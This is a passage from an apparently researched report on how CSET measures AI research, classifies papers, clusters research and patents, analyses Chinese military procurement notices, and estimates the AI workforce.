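| Papers citing it | 12 | 5, including 2 that also cite the preprint | 15 |

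When CSET merges versions of the same paper, it takes the title and abstract from the latest version and the year from the earliest. Without merging, CSET would count two versions as two papers and split the citations between them, which could keep the work off a list of highly cited research.

CSET chose these rules by testing alternatives on pairs of records that people had already judged. They work less well when information is missing. ETO reports that about half of the articles in the corpus have no abstract and about a fifth have no named author. A paper with a Chinese title in one database and an English title in another has to match on other fields.

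CSET assigns papers to countries based on the organizations that authors name on each paper. A paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford therefore counts toward the U.S. total. CSET has no country for 28 percent of the distinct organizations in the corpus. It also does not group the branches of a company, so "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" remain separate.

Licensing terms prevent CSET from releasing the corpus, so outsiders cannot fully repeat its studies. They can check some of the labeling, because CSET publishes its subject labels for the papers in OpenAlex, an open database. ETO's *Documentation* for that dataset says the labels are updated monthly, and CSET (2026) posted a release in May.

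### Finding the papers about AI

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI, and their vocabulary changes quickly. Outside experts consulted by the publisher Elsevier could not agree on a list of AI keywords. CSET derived its definition from AI researchers' own behavior, as Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) explained in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*.

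Authors who post a paper on arXiv choose subject labels for it, and editors review their choices. Dunham and colleagues counted a paper as AI if it had any of six labels: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, robotics or multiagent systems. About 107,000 of the 1.06 million papers from 2010 to 2019 qualified. The team used 80 percent of the papers to train a classifier to predict from a title and abstract whether a paper had any of the six labels. They built the classifier from SciBERT, a language model already trained on scientific text.

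Three measures show how well a classifier works:

- Precision = AI papers correctly flagged ÷ all papers flagged
- Recall = AI papers correctly flagged ÷ all AI papers
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier that flagged every paper would have perfect recall but very low precision. F1 combines the two and is closer to the lower one, so a model needs high recall and precision to get a high F1.

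Dunham and colleagues compared the classifier with a list of 100 keywords that CSET had compiled in 2019. The keywords had 76 percent precision but only 43 percent recall, for an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.55. The classifier had 83 percent precision, 85 percent recall and an F1 of 0.84. The keywords worked best on papers from 2019 and steadily worse on older ones, because the field's language had changed.

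CSET later switched to SPECTER, a model that had also learned from citations between papers, and trained it on a much larger set of arXiv papers. Schoeberl and colleagues reported 89 percent precision and 87 percent recall for this version on a test set of 234,353 papers, 37,136 of them about AI. At those rates, the classifier found about 32,300 AI papers, missed about 4,800 and wrongly flagged about 4,000 others. The two kinds of error nearly cancel, so the total count of AI papers is more accurate than the individual labels.

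Precision could be lower outside arXiv, where AI papers are rarer. In the test, the classifier wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the non-AI papers. If 40 of every 1,000 papers were about AI, roughly the proportion in the wider corpus, the same error rates would give 35 correct flags and 19 wrong ones, for a precision of about 64 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because history or nursing papers are easier to rule out than the mathematics and physics papers on arXiv. CSET can't measure it directly because it has no reliable labels for the whole corpus.

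Papers from 13 leading AI conferences provide a partial check. The SPECTER classifier flagged 81 percent of them. Some of the misses are defensible, such as a 2013 study of Silk Road, an anonymous online market, from a conference on the World Wide Web.

Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024), in *AI on AI*, instead used OpenAI's GPT models to label papers as about AI or not, then trained a SPECTER classifier on those labels. It flagged 82 percent of a smaller set of papers from the same conferences, compared with 73 percent for the arXiv-trained version. But this test can't measure false positives, because it contains only papers that are supposed to count as AI, so a classifier that applies the label too readily can still score well. In a separate test against GPT's labels, the new classifier had 92 percent recall but only 70 percent precision. CSET has kept arXiv as the basis of its AI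 labels.

The classifier works only on English text. For Chinese, Schoeberl and colleagues recommended searching for 35 Chinese terms, including "deep learning" and "facial recognition". They had not tested this search on Chinese papers, and they warned that the English keywords' poor results called for careful manual review. A large part of the total relied on the Chinese search, since papers with at least some Chinese text made up 16 to 26 percent of the AI papers they found, depending on the method.

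### Chips, cybersecurity, language models and AI safety

CSET added three more subjects in December 2024. For cybersecurity, Aiken and colleagues again trained SPECTER on arXiv labels. For chips and large language models (LLMs), which had no suitable labels, they used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They first prompted Gemini to summarize a paper's purpose and methods in a sentence, using its title and abstract. They then prompted it to decide from that summary whether the paper was about developing LLMs, designing or making chips, or neither. This required far fewer hand-labeled examples than training a classifier.

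CSET's AI safety classifier needed more human judgment. ETO defined the subject broadly, to include robustness, unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment, and its staff labeled 2,806 papers by hand. They then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them based on particular words, venues or dates, and used the rules to generate labels for training a model. When other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of the papers, they agreed with the original label 75 percent of the time, so no classifier can be much more reliable than that.

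| Subject | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, original classifier | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| AI, 2023 classifier | 89% | 87% | 88% |
| Cybersecurity | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| LLM development | 88% | 100% | 93% |
| Chip design and fabrication | 86% | 73% | 79% |
| AI safety | 73% | 80% | 76% |

CSET used different test papers for different subjects, so small gaps between these scores mean little. Despite the perfect recall for LLMs, CSET can still miss papers on the subject, because Gemini processes only papers that the AI classifier has already flagged.

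Readers can use the scores to correct a published total. Multiplying the number of flagged papers by precision removes those flagged wrongly, and dividing by recall adds back those missed. CSET's methods flagged 1,198,381 papers published since 2010 as being about chips. With precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.73, the corrected total is 1,198,381 × 0.86 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.41 million. If the test sample was representative, the published total was about 15 percent too low.

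### How the method changes country totals

Schoeberl and colleagues also compared four ways of finding AI papers in the merged corpus. They used about 72.6 million publications from 2010 onward, each with at least one citation link to another. Two of the methods were the arXiv-trained classifier and a search for English and Chinese keywords.

Another method assigns each paper to fields of study. CSET converts the paper's text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for text describing each field, taken from Wikipedia and the sources it cites. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the paper's list, *p*, and the field's list, *f*, as (*p* · *f*) ÷ (|*p*| × |*f*|). A score near 1 means the texts are closely related. Schoeberl and colleagues counted a paper as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three best-matching fields.

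The remaining method used research clusters, which are groups of papers linked by citations. If most of the papers in a cluster appeared to be about AI, the team counted every paper in it.

| Method | AI papers found | With a U.S. author | With a Chinese author | Conference papers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 13% | 44% | 50% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 13% | 41% | 44% |
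| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 14% | 38% | 81% |
| Research clusters | 1.73 million | 13% | 35% | 76% |

"Chinese author" here means an author at an institution in China. The American share barely changes from method to method, while the Chinese share varies by nine percentage points. There are about 3.4 Chinese papers for every American one by keyword search, but only 2.7 by the classifier or the clusters. China leads on every method, but the size of its lead depends on which one is used.

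The methods disagree even more about which papers belong. About 5 million papers were selected by at least one method, but only 595,000 were selected by all four. Fields of study and the classifier produced similar totals, but only 56 percent of the papers in either group are also in the other. The classifier has the strongest support because it did best on both the conference papers and arXiv's labels, though it had been trained on arXiv data.

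### Research clusters and the Map of Science

The Map of Science lets users explore research without choosing keywords in advance. CSET launched a prototype in October 2021. The current version shows nearly 92,000 research clusters as dots, with related clusters generally closer together. A dot's color shows the cluster's main discipline, and its size shows how many papers the cluster has gained in the past five years.

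Until December 2025, CSET formed clusters from citations alone. It now also uses a multilingual language model to link papers with similar titles and abstracts. The Leiden algorithm then sorts this network of papers into groups, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the clusters. It tries many random groupings and picks the one with the highest modularity, a measure of how many more links papers have within their own group than chance would produce.

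Because the process is partly random, a paper can end up in different clusters on different runs. CSET reduces this problem by leaving out links that make the results unstable and papers with too few connections. A paper helps form the clusters only if it is more than four years old and cites at least 10 others, or is more than 1,000 days old and both cites and is cited by at least one other paper. CSET then breaks up any cluster with fewer than 50 papers and moves each of its papers to the cluster it is most closely connected to. It adds the papers it had left out in the same way.

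The age requirement is a serious limit for a fast-moving subject. CSET last rebuilt the clusters in December 2025, so papers published after about March 2023 did not help form them. A line of research that began in 2024 can appear only in clusters defined by older papers. CSET adds new papers to existing clusters, but the map does not show how fields split or merged over time. Some clusters may also reflect a shared language rather than a shared subject.

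Each cluster has labels for its three most common disciplines and fields, along with five key phrases that software extracts from its papers. A cluster counts as an AI cluster if at least 10 percent of its papers from the past five years are about AI, so a search for AI clusters can return one in which 90 percent of recent papers are about something else. Users can set a stricter threshold.

CSET also forecasts which clusters will grow unusually fast. ETO's *Documentation* for the map defines "extreme growth" as at least 8 percent a year over the next three years, or about 26 percent in total. The model bases its forecasts on how recent a cluster's papers and their citations are, how many of the papers appeared in top journals and conferences, and how fast the cluster has already grown. It makes no forecast for clusters with fewer than 20 papers from the past 12 months, so it cannot identify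 the smallest new fields. It currently forecasts extreme growth for about 5 percent of clusters. CSET published its evaluation of the model in 2021, when CSET still built clusters only from citations, so the results may not apply fully to the current clusters.

Probasco and Schoeberl (2024), in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, showed how an organization might use the map. They started with papers that the U.S. Defense Department had written or funded, which appeared in 34,387 of the 85,643 clusters then on the map. To narrow these down, they kept clusters where the department's papers were central or highly cited, where other clusters were using the research, and where at least half the papers were about AI. They wanted no more than 20 clusters, because they guessed that experts could not review more.

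They then gave the shortlist, which included soft robotics and neural radiance fields, a way of reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from images, to AI researchers who had worked with the department. The experts relied mostly on the lists of important papers to work out what each cluster was about. Probasco and Schoeberl warned that "data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions." Their experiment did not test whether the chosen fields became important, so it is better evidence that experts can use the map to find unfamiliar research than that they can use it to predict what will succeed.

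### Project Atlas

CSET is now using language models to make this material easier to understand, as part of Project Atlas. Google.org gave $2 million for the project, according to CSET's *Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology Awarded $2M Google.org Funding*. The plans in CSET's *Project Atlas* include better data on papers and patents, new ways to predict growth, and a Map of Patents.

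In April 2026, CSET added a title and a summary to each research cluster. To write them, it gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview the cluster's main fields, its key phrases and the titles of its 10 most central papers. CSET then uses another prompt to revise the summary and keep it neutral and short. Users can now point at a dot to learn what it represents, instead of guessing from a list of phrases.

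The model does not receive the papers themselves, so it may wrongly infer connections from their titles. ETO acknowledges this risk, and its staff have checked some of the clusters by hand, but false statements may remain in the others. The lists of papers are a more reliable guide to what a cluster contains.

CSET groups patents into about 116,000 clusters. It first combines filings for the same invention in different countries into a single patent family. It then links families by citations, similar text and similar official categories. It runs the clustering algorithm five times and keeps only the links between families that fall in the same cluster in at least two runs.

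CSET has not yet decided how best to connect patents with research papers. It put that question to 16 experts from government, industry, universities and nonprofits in May 2026, and CSET's *Creating ATLAS* summarizes the meeting. Connecting the two well would help analysts follow an idea from a laboratory to a product, which they can't do with papers or patents alone.

### Comparing countries

Many papers have authors in more than one country, and there are two common ways to divide the credit:

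- Whole count = the number of papers with at least one author in the country
- Fractional count = the sum, over all papers, of the country's authors ÷ all authors

CSET uses whole counting, so a paper by one American and one Japanese researcher adds one to each country's total, as Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* explains. Hung (2025) instead used fractional counting in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* to avoid crediting the same paper twice.

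The choice between whole and fractional counting can change which country is ahead. Suppose American researchers write three papers alone and four with an equal number of European authors, while Chinese researchers write six alone. Whole counting gives the United States seven papers and China six. Fractional counting gives the United States only five, because it gets half the credit for each joint paper, and China still has six. Whole counting favors countries that collaborate widely. CSET uses it because a list of authors does not show how much each one contributed.

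CSET's findings on highly cited research depend on how "highly cited" is defined, so each finding needs to be quoted with its definition. CSET ranks each paper against others from the same year, because older papers have had longer to collect citations, and then sets a cutoff. Using the top 5 percent of AI papers, CSET found that China rose from half the U.S. number of such papers in 2010 to parity in 2019. With the top 10 percent, CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* found that China had passed the United States in 2016. ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, put China first in total output but the United States first in highly cited work.

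In 2021, 28 percent of highly cited AI papers with a U.S. author also had a Chinese one. These joint papers made up about 17 percent of China's highly cited total. Because both percentages count the same papers, China must have had about 1.6 times (28 ÷ 17) as many highly cited papers as the United States. Without the joint papers, the ratio rises to about 1.9. But the joint papers also show how much each country's best research depends on the other, which can't be seen in a simple ranking.

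CSET tested how much such choices matter by comparing its results with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that tracks critical technologies. Both looked at the most-cited 10 percent of papers from 2018 to 2022. CSET found the United States ahead in machine learning and natural language processing. ASPI found China ahead in machine learning and the two countries roughly level in natural language processing.

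The two organizations had used different databases and different methods for finding relevant papers, dividing credit and calculating citation rankings. The comparison shows that reasonable methods can produce different leaders, but not which choice mattered most, because CSET did not change one at a time.

Language coverage also affects the counts. CSET included CNKI in its early corpus because most other databases mainly cover English, and it warned in 2022 that its counts could differ from those of studies that left CNKI out. The loss of CNKI has now changed the published figures. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025) described CSET's country data as covering English- and Chinese-language papers from 2014 to 2022. The 2026 version covers 2016 to 2024, but only papers with an English title or abstract. Someone who joined the two series could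 mistake this change for a fall in Chinese research.

### What publication data miss

Databases take time to add new papers, and ETO warns that the most recent two years may be substantially incomplete. As of December 2026, an apparent drop in papers from 2025 or 2026 could therefore be a delay in adding them. Citations take even longer to accumulate. Comparing papers from the same year corrects for age, but a few early citations can determine whether a recent paper ranks near the top or the middle. These delays matter more for AI than for a slow field such as geology, because two-year-old AI data can predate several generations of models.

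Unpublished work is a larger gap. Military laboratories keep research secret, and companies may protect a discovery or never write it up. CSET says it cannot estimate how much of this work exists. ETO found that company authors contributed to only 7 percent of the roughly 1.34 million English-language AI articles published between 2017 and 2022. That figure is a poor measure of companies' share of AI progress, because it counts minor papers and major advances equally and leaves out secret work.

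This is the most serious problem for the study of frontier AI. A country's paper count can miss a company that trains the world's most capable system without publishing, and it can include hundreds of university papers that nobody uses. CSET therefore advises against treating research output as a measure of technological leadership, and it also considers patents, investment, market share and what companies can do.

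Analysts can use the merged corpus to compare Chinese and American publishing, but they can't use it to learn how a company's unreleased models behave. CSET favors proposals that reuse existing data, so this limit could have led it to study competition between countries even if its staff had been just as interested in misalignment.

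## Reading Chinese-language sources

CSET reads Chinese documents to study what the Chinese government plans to do and what its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is buying, because counts of research papers can't show either. The documents include national plans, ministry notices, news commentary and thousands of PLA purchasing notices. Few of them exist in English, and most American policymakers can't read the originals.

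### How a document becomes evidence

CSET can take a Chinese document through four steps. Staff find it, run it through machine translation, send it to a professional translator if the exact wording matters, and give it to an analyst who knows the subject. Many documents skip a step. For example, staff don't need to search for a five-year plan, and having 9,000 tender notices professionally translated would cost too much.

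Scout, a tool CSET released on its ETO website in 2023, collects and summarizes articles about emerging technology from influential Chinese media. It combines machine translation and language models with human labeling and review by subject experts. English-speaking users can scan the summaries to decide which originals to read closely. Scout covers only the outlets CSET selected, so a subject missing from it may still be widely discussed in China. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes updates to several other ETO tools but does not mention Scout.

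The data team can also translate large batches of documents with Google's cloud translation service. CSET calls the results "rough-and-ready," but they are good enough for sorting thousands of documents or finding the few relevant ones. In its newest work on the Chinese military, CSET has used an OpenAI language model to translate notices and extract the details of each project.

Professional translation is slower and more careful. Ben Murphy's translation service takes requests from outside CSET as well as from its analysts. Each translation comes with a short synopsis, a description of the source and notes on terminology. The source description can matter as much as the text, because an order from China's cabinet carries more weight than a professor's essay.

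By the end of 2023 the service had translated 510 documents, and CSET had published 192 of them, or 38 percent. The best known include China's 14th Five-Year Plan and "Made in China 2025," an industrial strategy. A few, such as Russia's national AI strategy, come from other countries. CSET's 2025 annual report does not update these totals, but the work has continued. In autumn 2026, its *Reports* page listed translations of a guide to using AI models in Chinese government offices, a notice on AI lessons in schools, and a press release denying that Chinese companies had copied American models by training on their outputs.

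An analyst still has to judge what the words mean in context. The Chinese word *mubiao*, for example, can mean a military target or an object that a camera should detect. A request for space *mubiao* detection could describe part of a weapon or a system for tracking satellites. Chinese engineers often use "unmanned" and "autonomous" interchangeably, so a keyword search for drones that steer themselves can also return remote-controlled ones.

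### Three studies of military purchasing

CSET has taken this method furthest with military purchasing. A PLA unit that wants a product publishes a requirement or a request for bids, then a contract award once it has chosen a supplier. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) treated requests as evidence of demand and awards as evidence of supply and, ultimately, capability. Most earlier analyses had focused on what China hoped to do with military AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues argued that contracts are a strong sign of what China considers useful now, because a military has limited money.

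CSET has since published two more studies using the same kind of source.

| Study | Documents | Period | AI-related documents | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) | Contract awards | April–November 2020 | 343 | What does the PLA buy, and from whom? |
| *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) | Contract awards | January 2023–December 2024 | 2,857 | Who supplies it? |
| *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) | Requests for proposals | January 2023–December 2024 | More than 9,000 | What does it want? |

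Fedasiuk and colleagues started with 66,207 records that the PLA and state-owned defense companies had published over eight months. Of these, 21,086 announced equipment contracts, and 18,354 of those contracts were public. The goods ranged from toilet seats to combat drones. The team searched the contract names for 14 broad terms, such as "algorithm," "robot," "unmanned" and "intelligent," and also used Elicit, an AI research assistant, to identify relevant contracts.

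That left 343 contracts, or 1.9 percent of the public ones. The team assigned them by hand to seven uses: autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, training, command and control, and target recognition. They then checked their choices with Elicit. CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat* singled out this check as funny.

The PLA seemed most interested in AI for analyzing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need maintenance, waging information warfare, and helping autonomous vehicles navigate and recognize targets. Most of its 273 AI suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. Only 8 percent of the suppliers, about 22, were on U.S. export control or sanctions lists. Some suppliers made a business of buying foreign parts or data and reselling them to Chinese defense companies under sanctions.

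The PLA's service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 public contracts. State-owned defense companies, regional commands and military research institutes awarded the rest, so much of the study concerns what the PLA's contractors, rather than the PLA itself, were buying.

Fedasiuk and colleagues also estimated that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the U.S. military. Multiplying China's $209 billion defense budget for 2021 by the 41 percent share that went to equipment in 2017 and the 1.9 percent of contracts that involved AI gives the same figure. If the team calculated it this way, they assumed that AI contracts cost as much on average as other equipment contracts. They called the figure a floor, partly because China's official budget leaves out several kinds of military spending.

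McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defense work. They searched award notices for a long list of Chinese terms, then classified each candidate in two ways. One applied a larger set of keywords to the project title, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to compare the notice with a written definition. The team accepted the results if they agreed, and a person read the notice and decided if they didn't.

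The model also extracted the price, the winner and the other bidders. McFaul and colleagues checked some of its output by hand and called it accurate, but they did not publish an error rate like those CSET gives for its classifiers of research papers. Their definition was broad, covering anything that "may involve" developing or deploying AI, hardware that might run it, and the collection or processing of data. A notice could qualify without any sign that the product contained a trained model.

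Chinese conglomerates often bid through subsidiaries, so the team credited each contract to the parent organization where it could. This reduced the number of organizations with at least two contracts from 439 to 338. The team sorted those 338 into state-owned enterprises, research institutions, and "nontraditional vendors," meaning companies that report no state ownership.

| Supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Total known value | Average known value |
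|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The first two figures for state-owned enterprises follow from other numbers in the study.)

Nontraditional vendors won almost half of these contracts but only about a quarter of their known value. The top winners were still mostly established defense suppliers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organization, won 92 contracts, and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won 90. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20.

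That company also shows how uncertain the categories are. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech recognition company that the United States put on its trade blacklist in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners included its own executives. Another nontraditional vendor, the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, had a founder from a state aircraft design institute and large investments from provincial governments. McFaul and colleagues acknowledged that many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Their results show that the PLA buys from many newer companies but don't establish that those companies are independent of the government.

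Their evidence about competition is weaker. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid on, close to the 63 percent for state-owned enterprises. The team took this to challenge the belief that state companies face little competition. But McFaul and colleagues pointed out that each notice names no more than three bidders. The comparison also covers only organizations that had already won at least twice. More than 2,200 of the 3,789 bidders won nothing, and if most of those were small private companies, the true success rates could differ widely.

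Purchasing did seem to be growing. The number of AI-related awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues reported this as a 16 percent increase, though their counts work out to 20 percent.

Some of the most useful findings concern universities, because American researchers may be working with them. East China Normal University won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute had rated that university a low risk for military ties. Eight other universities with at least two contracts did not appear in the institute's tracker. An American university deciding whether to accept a research partner could use this information even if the dataset is incomplete.

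In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) shifted the focus from suppliers to requests. They used GPT-4.1-mini to translate more than 9,000 notices, then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations they relied on against the Chinese text. They focused on intelligence, communications, cyber operations, targeting and command.

The PLA wanted help detecting submarines and tracking satellites, two areas in which the United States has had an advantage. Other units asked for software to predict political unrest from news and social media, or to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. One request described a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes, or realistic fake recordings of people. Another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

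Most budgets were small, and many deadlines were only three to six months away. Probasco and colleagues inferred that the PLA was testing many ideas cheaply and expected some to fail. They did not count requests by type, because many notices were vague or covered several technologies. Their claims about what the PLA emphasizes therefore depend on their own interpretation of the notices.

Some of their advice to Washington was competitive, such as investing in ways to hide from Chinese sensors and continuing to limit chip exports. But they also recommended talks with China about software that advises commanders, because relying on it too heavily could cause a miscalculation and escalate a crisis. Open Philanthropy had worried about dangers of this kind when it founded CSET. Their study of Chinese military purchases thus addressed AI accidents, but it did not consider whether the software might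 pursue aims of its own.

### What tender notices can prove

A tender notice is good evidence of what a particular unit wanted and when, which can be enough to disprove a sweeping claim. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick (2026), in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, countered this with the PLA's own requests. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory sought 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, to run Chinese language models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling. Another unit had asked to rent time on restricted Nvidia chips through a cloud service.

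McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026, as well as many notices that required Chinese technology. They said they could not tell how widely the PLA uses American chips. A request does not show that the chips arrived. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, found Nvidia's A100 chip in 177 procurement records despite a ban that began in October 2022. It also found failed tenders and shortages of suppliers, so at least some buyers did not get what they requested.

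An award is better evidence than a request, but it does not show that the product worked or that soldiers use it. Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote that the PLA had "ostensibly received" what it paid for. Probasco and colleagues said they had no information on how well the requested systems performed.

An unknown amount of the PLA's buying is secret. In the 2020 records, about a quarter of all records and an eighth of contract awards were marked confidential or secret, with little information available about them. These figures are a rough minimum, because any purchases too sensitive for the PLA to announce would add to them. Many of the most important projects are probably classified, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems among the public notices.

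The known sums are also small. About three-quarters of the awards in the 2025 study listed a price, and these totaled $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. The first study counted 343 contracts and the second 2,857, but they covered different lengths of time, used different definitions of AI and drew on a different mix of buyers, so the increase can't be treated as growth.

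CSET's researchers state most of these limits in their reports, but have made stronger claims elsewhere. The 2025 study said it was unclear whether Beijing's policy had caused the trends it found, and that the data did not support broader statements about China's AI defense industry. A month later, in Foreign Policy, McFaul and Bresnick wrote that their data left "little doubt" that the merging of military and civilian technology had become a reality. CSET went further in its annual report, saying it uses these records to assess what China will do "before they do it." The records reveal plans, but nobody has yet shown how often those plans succeed.

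### Is China pursuing artificial general intelligence?

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang use Chinese sources to study the longer-term question of how China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at nearly everything. CSET's Peer Watch team, which studies how rival countries develop and acquire technology, found in several 2025 reports that China was pursuing AGI aggressively and in many different ways. The team thought American companies were concentrating more narrowly on generative AI, which produces text and images.

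Hannas and Chang made a related argument in The Diplomat in November 2025. They wrote that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models rival American ones, had persuaded Westerners to take Chinese AI seriously. But it had also led them to assume that large statistical models were China's only path to AGI, when Chinese researchers were seriously pursuing several others. If Hannas and Chang are right, an analyst who tracks only language models and the chips needed to train them could miss a breakthrough.

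How much this reveals about China's intentions is open to dispute, partly because of translation. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI," which describes a chatbot that handles many ordinary tasks. A city government that promises to develop it may mean either, or may not have thought about the difference. The term needs a translator's note explaining this ambiguity.

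Comparing all of China's research with the strategies of a few American companies also makes China look more varied than a comparison with American universities would. A large research system will produce papers on many approaches, most of which will receive little money. McFaul and Bresnick, also at CSET, wrote that commercial laboratories, rather than the Chinese government, are developing China's most capable models.

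Other Chinese documents suggest a focus on applying existing AI. The guide for government offices that CSET translated recommends AI for paperwork, surveillance and predicting natural disasters. Probasco and colleagues likewise wrote that China trails the United States in frontier models but is working to adopt AI throughout its military. China could also be seeking AGI, and documents that list priorities can't show which goal matters more. Figures on how much money and computing power each approach receives would be better evidence.

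The Peer Watch team worried that China's varied approach could threaten American leadership in AI. This is some evidence that expertise shaped CSET's research, since specialists in Chinese technology took up AGI and treated it mainly as a contest between countries. It also shows that studying China did not lead CSET to ignore advanced AI.

### China restricts its databases

CSET's work depends on access to Chinese sources, which China can withdraw. In March 2023, CSET learned that its access to CNKI, a Chinese academic database, was changing. The Wall Street Journal later reported that China had tightened foreign access to several databases, partly because reports by American think tanks had alarmed Beijing. The newspaper named CSET as one of those think tanks and cited its use of CNKI and other open sources.

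CSET did not dispute that account in its published reply. Its director of external affairs, Lynne Weil, said that many other organizations and university libraries had received the same news. She called the disruption "dismaying" and a loss for researchers, particularly those who study China, but said it would not discourage CSET from doing its work. The number of libraries affected suggests a general policy rather than a punishment aimed at CSET, though CSET's reports could have helped prompt that policy.

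CSET has not regained access to CNKI and now has to count research papers without it. Individual analysts may still be able to get some articles through other routes, but those routes don't replace a database they can search and count in bulk.

Purchasing notices are harder for Beijing to close off. The PLA publishes them partly to attract commercial companies outside the traditional defense industry, and it can't easily hide a notice from foreigners while showing it to thousands of potential bidders. The requests from 2023 and 2024 that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, but McFaul and Bresnick found newer ones, so the PLA kept publishing them after CSET's first study showed how much they revealed.

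CSET's purpose is to publish, and it seeks attention for what it finds, whereas an intelligence agency would keep such a source quiet. The 2025 study appeared as an exclusive in The Wall Street Journal and was the centerpiece of a conference with the chairman of the House committee on China. The publicity helps the research reach policymakers, but Chinese officials can also see which documents foreigners find useful.

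CSET has become more guarded because the material is sensitive, and its work is now harder to check. In 2021 CSET posted the raw contract data behind *Harnessed Lightning* publicly on GitHub. In 2026 Probasco and colleagues quoted from requests without citing the individual documents, because the originals had gone offline and the researchers considered them sensitive. Readers with questions about a source have to ask the researchers.

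## Measuring where AI researchers study, work and move

CSET also studies talent flow, the movement of students and workers between countries, universities and employers. Most of this work is about whether foreigners who earn advanced degrees in the United States stay there. If most go home, American universities are training other countries' workforces, including China's, but if most stay, visa restrictions would drive away people the country has already paid to train.

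A talent-flow study needs a definition of an AI worker, a way to follow people over time, and a rule for deciding where they are from.

### Who counts as an AI worker

CSET used to count everyone in occupations involved in building AI as an AI worker. With current data, that method gives nearly 28 million American AI workers. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) counted only people who help design, train or deploy AI systems, and estimated that there were about 519,000 in March 2026, or 0.3 percent of the workforce.

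Other researchers count any job whose advertisement lists an AI skill, which could include a marketing job that mentions a chatbot. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025), from the Biden White House, instead sorted university degrees into those relevant to AI software and those relevant to AI hardware. Degrees are easy to count, but many graduates with these degrees never work in AI.

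CSET's new definition includes any role that clearly contributes to the technical development of an AI system. It also includes roles that may contribute, if they clearly require AI expertise. It covers a project manager on a team that builds AI, for example, but not a cloud database administrator.

CSET trained a classifier to apply this rule to 485 million job advertisements. In a test on 108 advertisements, it found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 63. At that error rate, it would have wrongly flagged more than 50 million advertisements in the full collection, but it flagged only 1.6 million. The test advertisements must have been much harder to sort than ordinary ones, so the test can't show how many of the 1.6 million were flagged correctly.

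Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita then used the advertisements to estimate the number of AI workers. They found that 52 percent of advertisements for data scientists were for AI development, so they counted 52 percent of employed data scientists as AI workers. They did the same for every other occupation, using that occupation's own percentage. This assumes that new openings resemble existing jobs, which nobody has tested for AI. If employers are now hiring more people to build AI than they did in the past, the method overstates the current AI workforce.

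PATHWISE, CSET's public map of where employers want AI and cybersecurity workers and where colleges train them, uses the same estimates. It also shows estimates of how many people already do such work in each state and metropolitan area. CSET launched the map in October 2025 and switched it to the narrower definition in June 2026, so figures from before the switch are not comparable with later ones.

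ETO's documentation shows that PATHWISE applies the national share for each occupation to every region, so it counts a data scientist in Omaha as just as likely to build AI as one in San Francisco. This probably makes AI work look more evenly spread than it is. The documentation also lists general business administration among the six degree subjects that count as AI education, so a university with a large business school can look like a major source of AI talent. PATHWISE has no figures on nationality, so it can't show whether foreign workers stay.

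### Following people from degree to job

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a U.S. government agency that funds research, runs two surveys of people with American doctorates. One asks new graduates where they intend to live in the following year, and the other asks a sample of past graduates where they live now. Other researchers search for career profiles online or use the employers listed on people's papers to work out where they are.

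| Source | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| NSF survey of new graduates | Where they plan to live | Plans change |
| NSF survey of past graduates | Where they live now | People abroad answer less often |
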